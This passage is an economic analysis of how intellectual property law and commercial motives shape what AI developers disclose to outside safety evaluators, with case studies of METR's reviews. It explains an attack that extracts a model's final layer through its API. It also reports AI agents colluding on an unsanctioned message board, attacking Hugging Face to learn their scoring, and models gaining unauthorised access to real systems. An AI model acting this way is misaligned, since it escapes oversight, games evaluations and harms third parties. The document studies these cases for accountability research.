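Lawmakers or courts could change the legal protection of models in at least three ways. They could strengthen trade secret law, for example by treating distillation as misappropriation. They could create an exclusive right in weights that survives publication, as copyright in books does. The closest existing right is the EU database right, which Wolters Kluwer's legal blog proposes for weights. Or they could weaken protection, for example by ruling that anyone may reverse engineer a model that the public can query. The effect of each change should depend on the kind of disclosure.

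**Public technical detail.** When a developer publishes a training method, rivals are certain to see it, so *p* is 1. Publication also ends trade secret protection, so under trade secret law *d* is 0. Strengthening that law makes secrecy safer but doesn't reduce what a developer loses by publishing. Stronger protection should therefore lead developers to publish less, just as other firms applied for fewer patents and named fewer customers.

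An exclusive right that survived publication would raise *d* for published weights. If it removed 70% of the loss from publishing, a model that would otherwise cost its developer $1 billion to publish would still cost $300 million, while an old model worth $5 million to its developer would cost $1.5 million. A benefit of $2 million would then justify publishing only the old model. The right should therefore lead developers to release more old or weak models, but few of their best. It would not cover training methods, so it would give developers no reason to publish them.

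Even if developers had an intellectual property right in their model weights, they would still have a reason to withhold tools and information. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a developer that sells to a company building an application. A competing developer later enters the market. Publishing tools and information makes the first developer's model easier to adapt, but the customer can reuse some of them to switch to the competitor, though its experience with the first model encourages it to stay.

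If experience matters little, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. If it matters more, the developer keeps the fee high but publishes less, to make switching harder. If it matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee to win more use and can again publish more, though not everything. The model covers business customers rather than safety researchers, but it suggests that two developers could respond differently to the same law if one's customers are more likely to leave than the other's.

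**General safety documents.** These include risk policies and summaries of test results. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that companies can more easily claim trade secrecy for "nuts and bolts" information than for general descriptions, which give rivals less to copy. Stronger trade secret law should therefore have little effect on disclosure of these documents, or slightly increase it, as it did with earnings forecasts.

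This reasoning applies only to the harm that rivals could do. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) defines proprietary information as any information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's future cash flows. An alarming test result fits that definition even if competitors learn nothing from it. Trade secret law may therefore have little effect on the developer's main reason for withholding such a result.

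Stronger trade secret law raises *d*, which lowers the expected cost of giving evaluators confidential access to a model. The saving depends on the kind of access. If black-box access has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the same $1 billion loss, the expected cost is $100,000, and a 70% reduction saves only $70,000. The saving should be larger for grey-box access, which can reveal parts of a model's design. Weaker law should lead developers to choose fewer evaluators and show them less.

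**White-box interpretability** carries the greatest chance of a leak and the greatest potential loss, so the law could save developers the most money here. It might still not change their decision. If the chance of a leak were 2%, the expected cost would be $20 million. If the law reduced that by 70%, the remaining $6 million would still be three times the benefit in the example. Technical protection that reduced the chance of a leak to 0.05% would, on its own, lower the expected cost to $500,000.

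The table gives a prediction for each combination. "Medium" means several reasons or studies support the prediction, and "low" means it rests mostly on the inequality.

| Legal change | Kind of disclosure | Prediction | Confidence | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger trade secret law | Public technical detail | Less | Medium | Developers publish at least as much about training and architecture as before |
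| Stronger trade secret law | General safety documents | Same or slightly more | Low | Developers publish clearly fewer or vaguer documents |
| Stronger trade secret law | Confidential evaluation | Slightly more, mainly grey-box | Low | Evaluators get no more depth, information or time |
| Stronger trade secret law | White-box interpretability | Little change for the strongest models | Low | Developers open those models to outsiders without new technical safeguards |
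| Exclusive right in weights | Public technical detail | More old weights, but no more training methods | Low | Releases of old weights do not rise, or publication of methods rises as well |
| Exclusive right in weights | General safety documents | Little change | Medium | A marked rise or fall follows the new right |
| Exclusive right in weights | Confidential evaluation | Little change | Low | Developers admit many more evaluators to unreleased models |
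| Exclusive right in weights | White-box interpretability | More work on newly released old models, little on the newest | Low | Researchers get white-box access to the newest models, or do no more work on old ones |
| Weaker protection | Public technical detail | Slightly more patents on methods, but no more weights | Low | Patents on methods do not rise, or developers release more weights |
| Weaker protection | General safety documents | Little change | Low | Developers publish clearly more or fewer documents |
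| Weaker protection | Confidential evaluation | Fewer evaluators, on stricter terms | Low | Developers admit as many evaluators on the same terms |
| Weaker protection | White-box interpretability | Stays rare unless technical protection improves | Medium | Access to closed models grows without better protection |

These tests would be hard to run. Earlier studies compared thousands of firms or more than a million patents, but only a handful of companies develop the strongest AI models. Several of them are in California, so a change in state law would affect all of those at once. And with so small a sample, a new chief executive or a security breach at one company could produce the same change in access as a new law. The best available test would compare developers covered by a new law with similar developers elsewhere over the same months.

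### Does the evidence transfer to AI?

Rivals could use leaked weights faster than most industrial secrets, because anyone with suitable chips can run a copied model, while a competitor that steals a chemical recipe may still need to build a plant. The loss from leaked weights is therefore larger than the loss from a leak in most industries that economists have studied. But evaluators rarely hold the weights. They are more likely to reveal a detail of the model's design or training, which a rival would need engineers and computing power to exploit.

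Beck Reed Riden note that a distilled copy can be much smaller and cheaper than the original model. A rival can make one from a released model without an evaluator's help, because any paying customer can collect the necessary outputs. Refusing researchers black-box access therefore protects little that customers don't already have, except before a model's release.

American courts can't enforce judgments against some of those who might copy a model. A company with no American assets, for example, could ignore a judgment. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs for training. The White House has made similar accusations against Chinese firms. Ruwitch (2026), in *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft*, reported on whether this practice, known as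 distillation, is illegal.

In the example with no damaging findings, the law must remove at least 60% of the expected loss before the developer grants access. A law that removes 70% of the loss from domestic leaks, but none from foreign ones, is too weak if foreign actors account for more than a seventh of the expected loss. Government penalties could help where lawsuits cannot. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), an article in a student political magazine, supports the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It also calls for the government to put Chinese laboratories that distil American models on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Such measures might deter copying, but export restrictions would not compensate the developer. The measures would affect researchers' access only if developers expected them to prevent leaks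 through researchers, rather than through ordinary customer accounts.

AI secrets also lose value quickly. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If the loss from a leak fell at the same rate, its expected cost would drop from $5 million to $2 million in about 11 months. The developer could then grant access without help from the law, if access was still worth $2 million. But the benefit of studying a model also falls as people stop using it, and if it fell as fast as the expected cost, the developer would never agree.

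Rapid change also weakens legal remedies. A court dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI after about nine months, and a successful suit could take much longer. By the time a court ordered a rival to stop using a training method, the rival might have replaced it. Deterrence would then depend mainly on the damages a rival expected to pay.

Employee mobility is one reason to expect a larger effect in AI than in other industries. California generally refuses to enforce agreements against joining a competitor, and Png found that patenting fell most in states that enforced such agreements weakly. However, firms in the patent studies were often choosing between patents and secrecy. A developer probably cannot patent its weights, so it may have little public disclosure to give up.

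### Motives that have nothing to do with protecting secrets from rivals

Even perfect intellectual property protection would leave *F* in place, and some of the harm from a leak would fall on people other than the developer.

The simplest of these motives is fear of bad publicity. The blog post *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers* suggests that developers worry about headlines saying researchers got their models to do frightening things. It argues that developers can give a moderate number of researchers limited access without losing control of the model. If so, the risk of a leak does not explain why developers refuse such access. The abstract of *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* instead says that developers refuse access to a model's internal computations because it risks exposing trade secrets. Neither source measures how much each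 motive matters.

An evaluator who needs a developer's permission for the next review has a reason to soften the current one, and evaluators are aware of this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. The reviewers found important gaps in the argument. They also warned that publishing criticism might discourage developers from sharing such arguments, and said they had tried to keep their own criticism constructive, which is reasonable in itself.

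A developer can reduce *F* by controlling what evaluators publish. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows why such control may lead to more testing. Suppose a good test result would raise a firm's profit by $3 million, a bad one would lower it by $3 million if customers learned of it, and the two are equally likely. If firms must publish every result, testing gains them nothing on average, so none will pay for a test.

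Now suppose that firms may stay silent and half of them test. A third of the silent firms are then hiding bad results, and customers' suspicion costs every silent firm $1 million. A firm that tests has an even chance of turning that loss into a $3 million gain, so the test is worth $2 million to it. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, compulsory disclosure reduces the value of testing but does not eliminate it.

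Likewise, a developer may let outside researchers investigate more thoroughly if it can keep the results private, but the public will then hear mainly about the favorable ones. Customers may also trust the published results less if they know the developer could have suppressed them, which reduces *B* as well as *F*.

Legal liability is another motive for limiting access. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models it was testing were dangerous and tested them without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. A cautious lawyer could still conclude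 that an outside evaluator's critical report might later be used as evidence that a developer knew about a danger.

But outside evaluation can also help a developer defend itself. OpenAI responded that it had commissioned and published an independent report on the attack (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Nothing suggests that this report prompted the lawsuit, which seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. A developer that had refused any outside investigation might find it harder to argue that it had acted responsibly. Liability could therefore make *F* larger or smaller, depending on how courts treat companies that look for problems and find them.

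Developers also worry about misuse. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model or study its safety filters learns how to get around its safeguards, and a leak could help criminals. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to carry out a cyberattack. Damages paid to the developer would not undo an attack on a hospital, for example. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from a US government agency, likewise separates the danger to trade secrets from the danger to controls on misuse.

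Some governments are turning this concern into a legal duty. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, an Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires developers of the largest models to protect weights from theft, tampering and unauthorised access. A leak could then bring penalties as well as commercial losses. Developers could still authorise researchers, but they might become more careful about whom they choose.

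Training data raises a different problem because it may contain material that other people own. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers may hide their datasets to protect themselves from copyright claims or accusations of mishandling personal data. If so, intellectual property law encourages secrecy even though the developer owns none of the rights. Better protection for weights would not make developers more open about their data, and stronger copyright for authors could make them more secretive.

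Access also takes staff time, especially when a developer has to set up new safeguards and supervise visitors. A more cynical explanation is that developers withhold access so that safety researchers will want to work for them. The blog post on deeper access says this is probably not a major reason, and it would be hard to tell this motive from an ordinary shortage of staff.

The reason a developer gives for its decision about access is weak evidence of its main motive. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that most organisations simply assert trade secrecy for software, even where the information may not qualify. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes similarly unclear motives in the industry's move away from openness. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said it would become obvious that releasing AI openly was unwise, while others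 noted that developers became secretive just as their models became commercially useful.

Researchers could learn more about a developer's reasons for objecting by changing the terms of a request. If a developer objects to a paper because it reveals a secret method, removing the method should settle the objection. If the developer still opposes publication, concern about bad publicity or liability is a more likely explanation.

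## What have developers shown outsiders, and does the economics explain it?

Since 2023, developers of the strongest AI models have told the public less about how they build them, while showing a few evaluators much more in confidence. Economics predicts this split for firms that rely on secrecy. A change in the law can't explain it, because American lawmakers and courts have neither clearly strengthened nor clearly weakened the protection of model weights over this period. The law changed much less than other conditions did, including money, leaks and a series of alarming incidents.

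### Published technical detail

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it published the model's size, its architecture and the mix of sources in its training data. Its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out all of this, along with the hardware, the computing power and the training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition. Companies rarely rank their reasons like this, and Sutskever had no obvious motive to play down safety.

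The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, shows how far the rest of the industry has moved in the same direction. Companies get one point for each of 100 kinds of information they adequately disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. The table shows the six companies that appear in all three editions.

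| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

Part of the overall fall reflects a change in what the researchers measured. They rewrote many of the 100 indicators for 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The six companies in the table averaged 36, 54 and 43, so their average fell by about 11 points, compared with 17 overall. That comparison still mixes old indicators with new ones.

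Scores also depend on how much work a company puts into reporting. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. Some of Anthropic's five-point fall may therefore be due to its not preparing a report. But AI21 Labs clearly disclosed less about training, since it published the computing power and energy it used in 2024 but not in 2025.

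What companies hide fits the economics fairly well. They were most secretive about training data and computing power, which a rival could use to work out how to build a similar model, and about how people use the models and with what effects. From usage figures, a rival could learn where the customers are, though not how to copy the model, much as it could from the customer names that listed firms began to leave out of their filings. Companies published more about their safety and capability tests, but they often described too little of the method for anyone to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions.

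Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, four such companies earned around five times as many points as the others for information about data, labour and computing power. Business customers may demand this information before they sign a contract, which would give these companies more reason to disclose it. IBM, which scored 95, also earns much of its money from services and would lose less if a rival learned how it trained a model.

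Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes instead that scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than industry-wide incentives. The wide spread of scores does not settle this, because companies with different customers and secrets face different incentives and would disclose different amounts even if they all cared equally. Incentives may also explain why five large developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all landed in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one.

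### How a leak through the API cost researchers a tool

In March 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that they had recovered the final layer of two small closed OpenAI models, ada and babbage, from the models' outputs. The attack cost less than $20.

Just before a language model picks its next token, it holds a list of *d* numbers, *h*, that represents the text so far. The final layer is a grid of weights, *W*, that turns this list into a score for each token in the vocabulary:

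*z* = *Wh*

In ada, the hidden dimension *d* is 1,024, while the vocabulary contains about 50,000 tokens. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 columns of *W*. Whatever the prompt, the list lies in a space of at most 1,024 dimensions, just as every point on a tabletop lies in one plane of a three-dimensional room. With enough outputs, an observer can count the dimensions of that space, which gives *d*, and find its orientation, which gives *W* up to an unknown change of coordinates. Outputs cannot reveal the coordinates, because *Wh* = (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*h*) for any invertible *d* × *d* matrix *G*.

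Carlini and colleagues also worked out, but did not publish, the hidden dimension of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo. They estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. Nobody can run a model from its final layer alone, so the direct commercial loss was small. But the hidden dimension is a clue to a model's size, which OpenAI had stopped publishing a year earlier.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. OpenAI had let customers raise or lower a chosen token's score and see how the reported probabilities moved. After the change, the reported probabilities no longer reflected the adjustment. Researchers had also been able to use this feature to calculate the probability of almost any token, including those too unlikely to appear in the short list that the API returned. Forecasting rare harmful replies, as Jones and colleagues did inside Anthropic, requires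 probabilities like these.

Researchers also lost a possible remedy for the versioning problem. Matthew Finlayson, Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and argued that it could make providers more accountable. The space that a model's outputs occupy acts as a signature, so outsiders could use it to detect unannounced changes to the model.

This was an easy decision for the developer. Few paying customers needed the feature, and once the method was public, further extraction was almost certain. The researchers hurt by the change had little to offer in return for keeping the feature. No court or legislature was involved, which suggests that a developer who can close a leak with a software update will do that before considering a lawsuit.

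### Hidden reasoning and the distillation campaigns

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of these steps but not the full text. It said it had weighed user experience, "competitive advantage" and the wish to keep the text useful for monitoring the model. Google and Anthropic moved towards summaries in 2025, although Anthropic offered the full text to some customers who asked its sales staff. By contrast, DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, shows its reasoning in full, and anyone can download the weights.

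OpenAI's later conduct helps show which of its reasons for hiding its models' reasoning mattered most. Its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, produce their full reasoning for anyone who runs them, and OpenAI let companies using the models decide what to show their own customers. If monitoring had been the main reason for hiding the text, it should have applied to these models too. Competitive advantage explains the difference more simply, because gpt-oss was weaker than OpenAI's best closed models and its reasoning was worth less to a rival.

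For many safety researchers, a summary of a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for the full text. Black-box auditing works best when the model's visible reasoning shows it using a planted bias, and a summary can omit the sentence that reveals this. Apollo Research could edit passages of o3's reasoning only because OpenAI cooperated.

Rivals want the same text. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said DeepSeek sometimes asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer. The exchanges were spread over roughly 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, which a busy ordinary customer could easily exceed. A developer that wants to catch such campaigns therefore has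 to look at who its customers are and what kinds of question they ask.

That is a problem for outside researchers, who also send long series of unusual, systematic questions. Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on education and security research accounts because the people running these campaigns often used such accounts to get access. An honest doctoral student may now wait longer for an account. The developer's inequality omits this burden because it models the researcher as the possible source of a leak. In this case the leak came through customers, but researchers bore part of the burden of stopping it. Developers acted before politicians proposed penalties for distillation.

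### What Anthropic has shown METR

Confidential access, by contrast, has increased, most clearly at Anthropic. Since 2025 the company has asked METR to review reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the full and the redacted drafts. It also told METR how much effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, had grown between models. Developers rarely publish this figure.

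Outsiders can seldom check whether a developer's claim of trade secrecy is true. METR had a rare chance to do so for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic cut five passages from the public version of its report, labelling four of the cuts "intellectual property protection" and the fifth as a public safety measure. METR read all five passages and thought the labels broadly fair, although one of the four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. METR would also have added operational security to the fifth label. It judged that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

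Anthropic's private answers changed METR's review more than the redacted passages did. METR asked over two dozen questions, and several of the replies led it to soften or drop a criticism. Others made it more cautious. For instance, Anthropic disclosed that one of its published experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability being tested but slightly more worried about errors in the rest of the report.

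METR was more critical of a separate report on whether AI could take over research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low, though METR agreed with the claim, largely because of evidence that had appeared after the model's release. The weak point was a small staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the risk. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. Neither problem had much to do with trade secrets.

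The withheld material mattered more in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

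Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its comments did not change their conclusions. So the public learned that the hidden examples were unfavourable, but not what they were. This looks like the pattern Dye described, in which a firm withholds information that would hurt it even if no competitor could use it. Anthropic may have had a different motive, though, since examples of failed monitoring might also help someone evade monitoring.

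### Employee-like access and the November redactions

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced much deeper access for METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators the material and let them publish reasoned conclusions. The same arrangement lowered the cost of disclosure in the earlier example.

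Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. It gave up its veto over publication but can still require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls within them. A Ukrainian news report on the announcement (Sizov, 2026) lists customer data, privileged legal material and information about model architecture among the categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This right makes it harder for a firm to pass off bad results as commercial secrets.

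Three weeks later METR published the results of an even longer visit. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, from August to October. A year earlier, Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's staff interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

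Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. That is broader than the agreed categories in its October announcement, although METR had begun work two months before the announcement.

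Anthropic's stated reason fits both a profit motive and a safety motive. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and someone who believes that rivals are moving dangerously fast has a safety reason not to help them. The redaction also protects Anthropic's lead. METR saw evidence about algorithmic progress and research bottlenecks that it could not publish, and the executives in Levin and colleagues' study would have kept such evidence secret to prolong their lead time. In this case, outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart from what Anthropic hid, because both would lead to the same redactions.

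One difference between the public and private versions of the August report is harder to explain by commercial secrecy. The public version described AI's speed-up of Anthropic's research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. It is hard to see how a competitor could profit from knowing that the figure was 1.97 rather than something below 2. Anthropic could reply that its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. Even so, the public wording was accurate but gave a more reassuring impression, and the classic disclosure models rule out misleading readers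 in this way.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without access to the private report, METR would have had a much weaker basis for that view, and the public would have had only Anthropic's wording.

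### Why access deepened

Trade secret law did not become stronger between METR's first review and its eleven-week visit. If anything, the distillation campaigns showed how little a lawsuit could do against a foreign rival. So in the inequality, the benefit *B* explains the change better than *d*, the share of loss that the law removes. Sizov reports that from late August onwards, new cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions emerged every week or two and increased the pressure for independent checks. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies publicly pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so it had something to lose by refusing access.

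Preparing to share material with an outside reader also had an unplanned benefit for Anthropic, because it exposed a gap in the company's own search for incidents. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while assembling material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts they had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, which came to light before METR had examined anything. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

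METR's sharp criticism in May also did not stop Anthropic from giving it employee-like access five months later. The cost of damaging findings, *F*, may therefore be smaller than the examples assumed, or a critical evaluator may make favourable verdicts more believable and so raise *B*. However, Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

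Evaluators who work this closely with a developer have other ties to it. METR took no payment for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and one team member had declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

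Access also had limits that commercial secrecy doesn't obviously explain. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in one of METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that confidential verdicts are enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of loss of control is too young for evaluators simply to verify a company's claims. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If that is right, an evaluator's verdict is closer to an expert opinion than to an audited account, and other scientists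 need the evidence in order to disagree with it. A financial auditor can keep the client's books private because the accounting rules are public, but AI evaluators have no such rules yet.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

The best-documented case at OpenAI followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined what the AI agents involved had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring their test. To assess motive, the investigators had to study the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI's customers see only in summary. METR published the findings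 on its own site under the investigators' names.

An attack on another company had already brought bad publicity, so refusing an investigation would not have kept the story quiet. OpenAI stood to lose less from the findings, and gain more from a credible account, than if nobody outside had known about the problem. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would allow an equally deep look at a hidden problem. Better evidence comes from a second exercise, in which METR and Redwood spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing how it monitors its own agents and published the weaknesses they found. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, and that METR has not verified this.

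Google and Meta have allowed less, as far as the public record shows, but both have taken part in confidential work. Outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also joined a pilot in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on the pilot, METR stated that none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

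A developer's public openness doesn't reliably predict what it shares in confidence. Anthropic scored only 46 on the 2025 index but has since given METR the deepest access on record. Meta scored 31, the lowest of the four, and still joined the pilot. A ranking based on public documents would not reflect most of what changed in 2026.

Much less has changed for the many researchers who do not work for METR or a government institute. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give outside researchers free API credits, which make black-box testing cheaper but do not allow deeper testing. OpenAI, but not Anthropic, earned a point on the 2025 index for disclosing a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its AI. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outside evaluators test their models before release.

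Developers have given deep access to a few trusted groups, as one would expect from Arrow's paradox. Those groups may lack some skills. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they are testing, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes. A university laboratory could not repeat METR's work at Anthropic.

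### Why some developers give weights away

Most developers who release their models' weights still withhold a good deal of other information. Wan and colleagues found two groups among developers with open flagship models. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more widely used, averaged 30. Anyone can download these three companies' models and study the internals, but the companies disclose little about the data and methods behind them. The embedded Linux companies Henkel studied were similarly selective about which parts of their own code they published.

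Meta gave an unusually clear explanation for releasing its Llama models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business, so releasing them did not undercut its revenue the way it would a closed provider's. Meta earns its money from advertising on services with billions of users. These services are what Teece calls complementary assets, and Meta could expect to profit from cheaper and better AI no matter who improved it.

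By July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing that, for safety reasons, Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model and said it hoped to open later versions, while its older Llama models remained available to download. Selective revealing predicts this mix once a company has a model that it thinks competitors would want, but safety concerns would also explain it. As a model ages, the commercial reason to keep it closed weakens faster than the safety reason, because its commercial value falls quickly while most of what a criminal could learn from it stays the same. If Meta releases Muse Spark's weights once better models are common, commercial interest will be the more likely reason for the delay, unless by then the dangerous abilities are freely available elsewhere or defences against them have improved.

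Other American companies have followed a similar course. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss two days before it launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed product. In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, which Elon Musk described as its best model of the previous year. Neither company had an exclusive right in the weights to protect it after publication, and both apparently judged that the models were no longer valuable enough to keep secret.

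DeepSeek fits this account less well, because it releases its best models when they are new. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that in a fast-moving field a closed model protects a company only briefly, and that openness helps to attract talented staff. The manufacturing executives who trusted lead time and know-how above legal protection held a similar view. A company trying to catch up also loses less when others copy it, and gains customers who might not trust a closed service run from China. As a result, the strongest models that safety researchers can examine freely come mostly from companies that are behind.

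### The predictions and the record

All twelve predictions about strengthening protection, weakening it or creating a right in weights are untested, because each depends on a legal change that has not happened. But the reasoning behind them also leads to predictions under current law, and some of those can be tested against the record of what developers have shown outsiders.

| Prediction from the same reasoning | Result so far | Main evidence |
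|---|---|---|
| Developers publish less technical detail as their models become more valuable | Supported | GPT-4's report, and lower index scores in 2025, though safety may explain part of this |
| General safety documents survive when technical detail disappears | Supported | Companies publish risk reports and test results but little about data or methods |
| After a leak, developers narrow the access that made it possible | Supported | Changes to APIs in 2024, and tighter account checks in 2026 |
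| Developers show more in confidence than in public | Supported at Anthropic and OpenAI | METR's reviews and investigations |
| When copying gets easier, developers admit fewer evaluators on stricter terms | Contradicted at Anthropic | Deeper access for METR eight months after Anthropic reported the distillation campaigns |
| Damaging findings make a developer less willing to grant access | Contradicted at Anthropic | Deeper access five months after METR's critical review in May |
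| Developers release weights mainly when a model is worth little to them | Supported for OpenAI and xAI, contradicted by DeepSeek | gpt-oss and Grok 2.5, against DeepSeek's newest models |
| White-box research on closed models stays rare without better technical protection | Untested | METR's new access covers internal tools and information, which need not include the weights |

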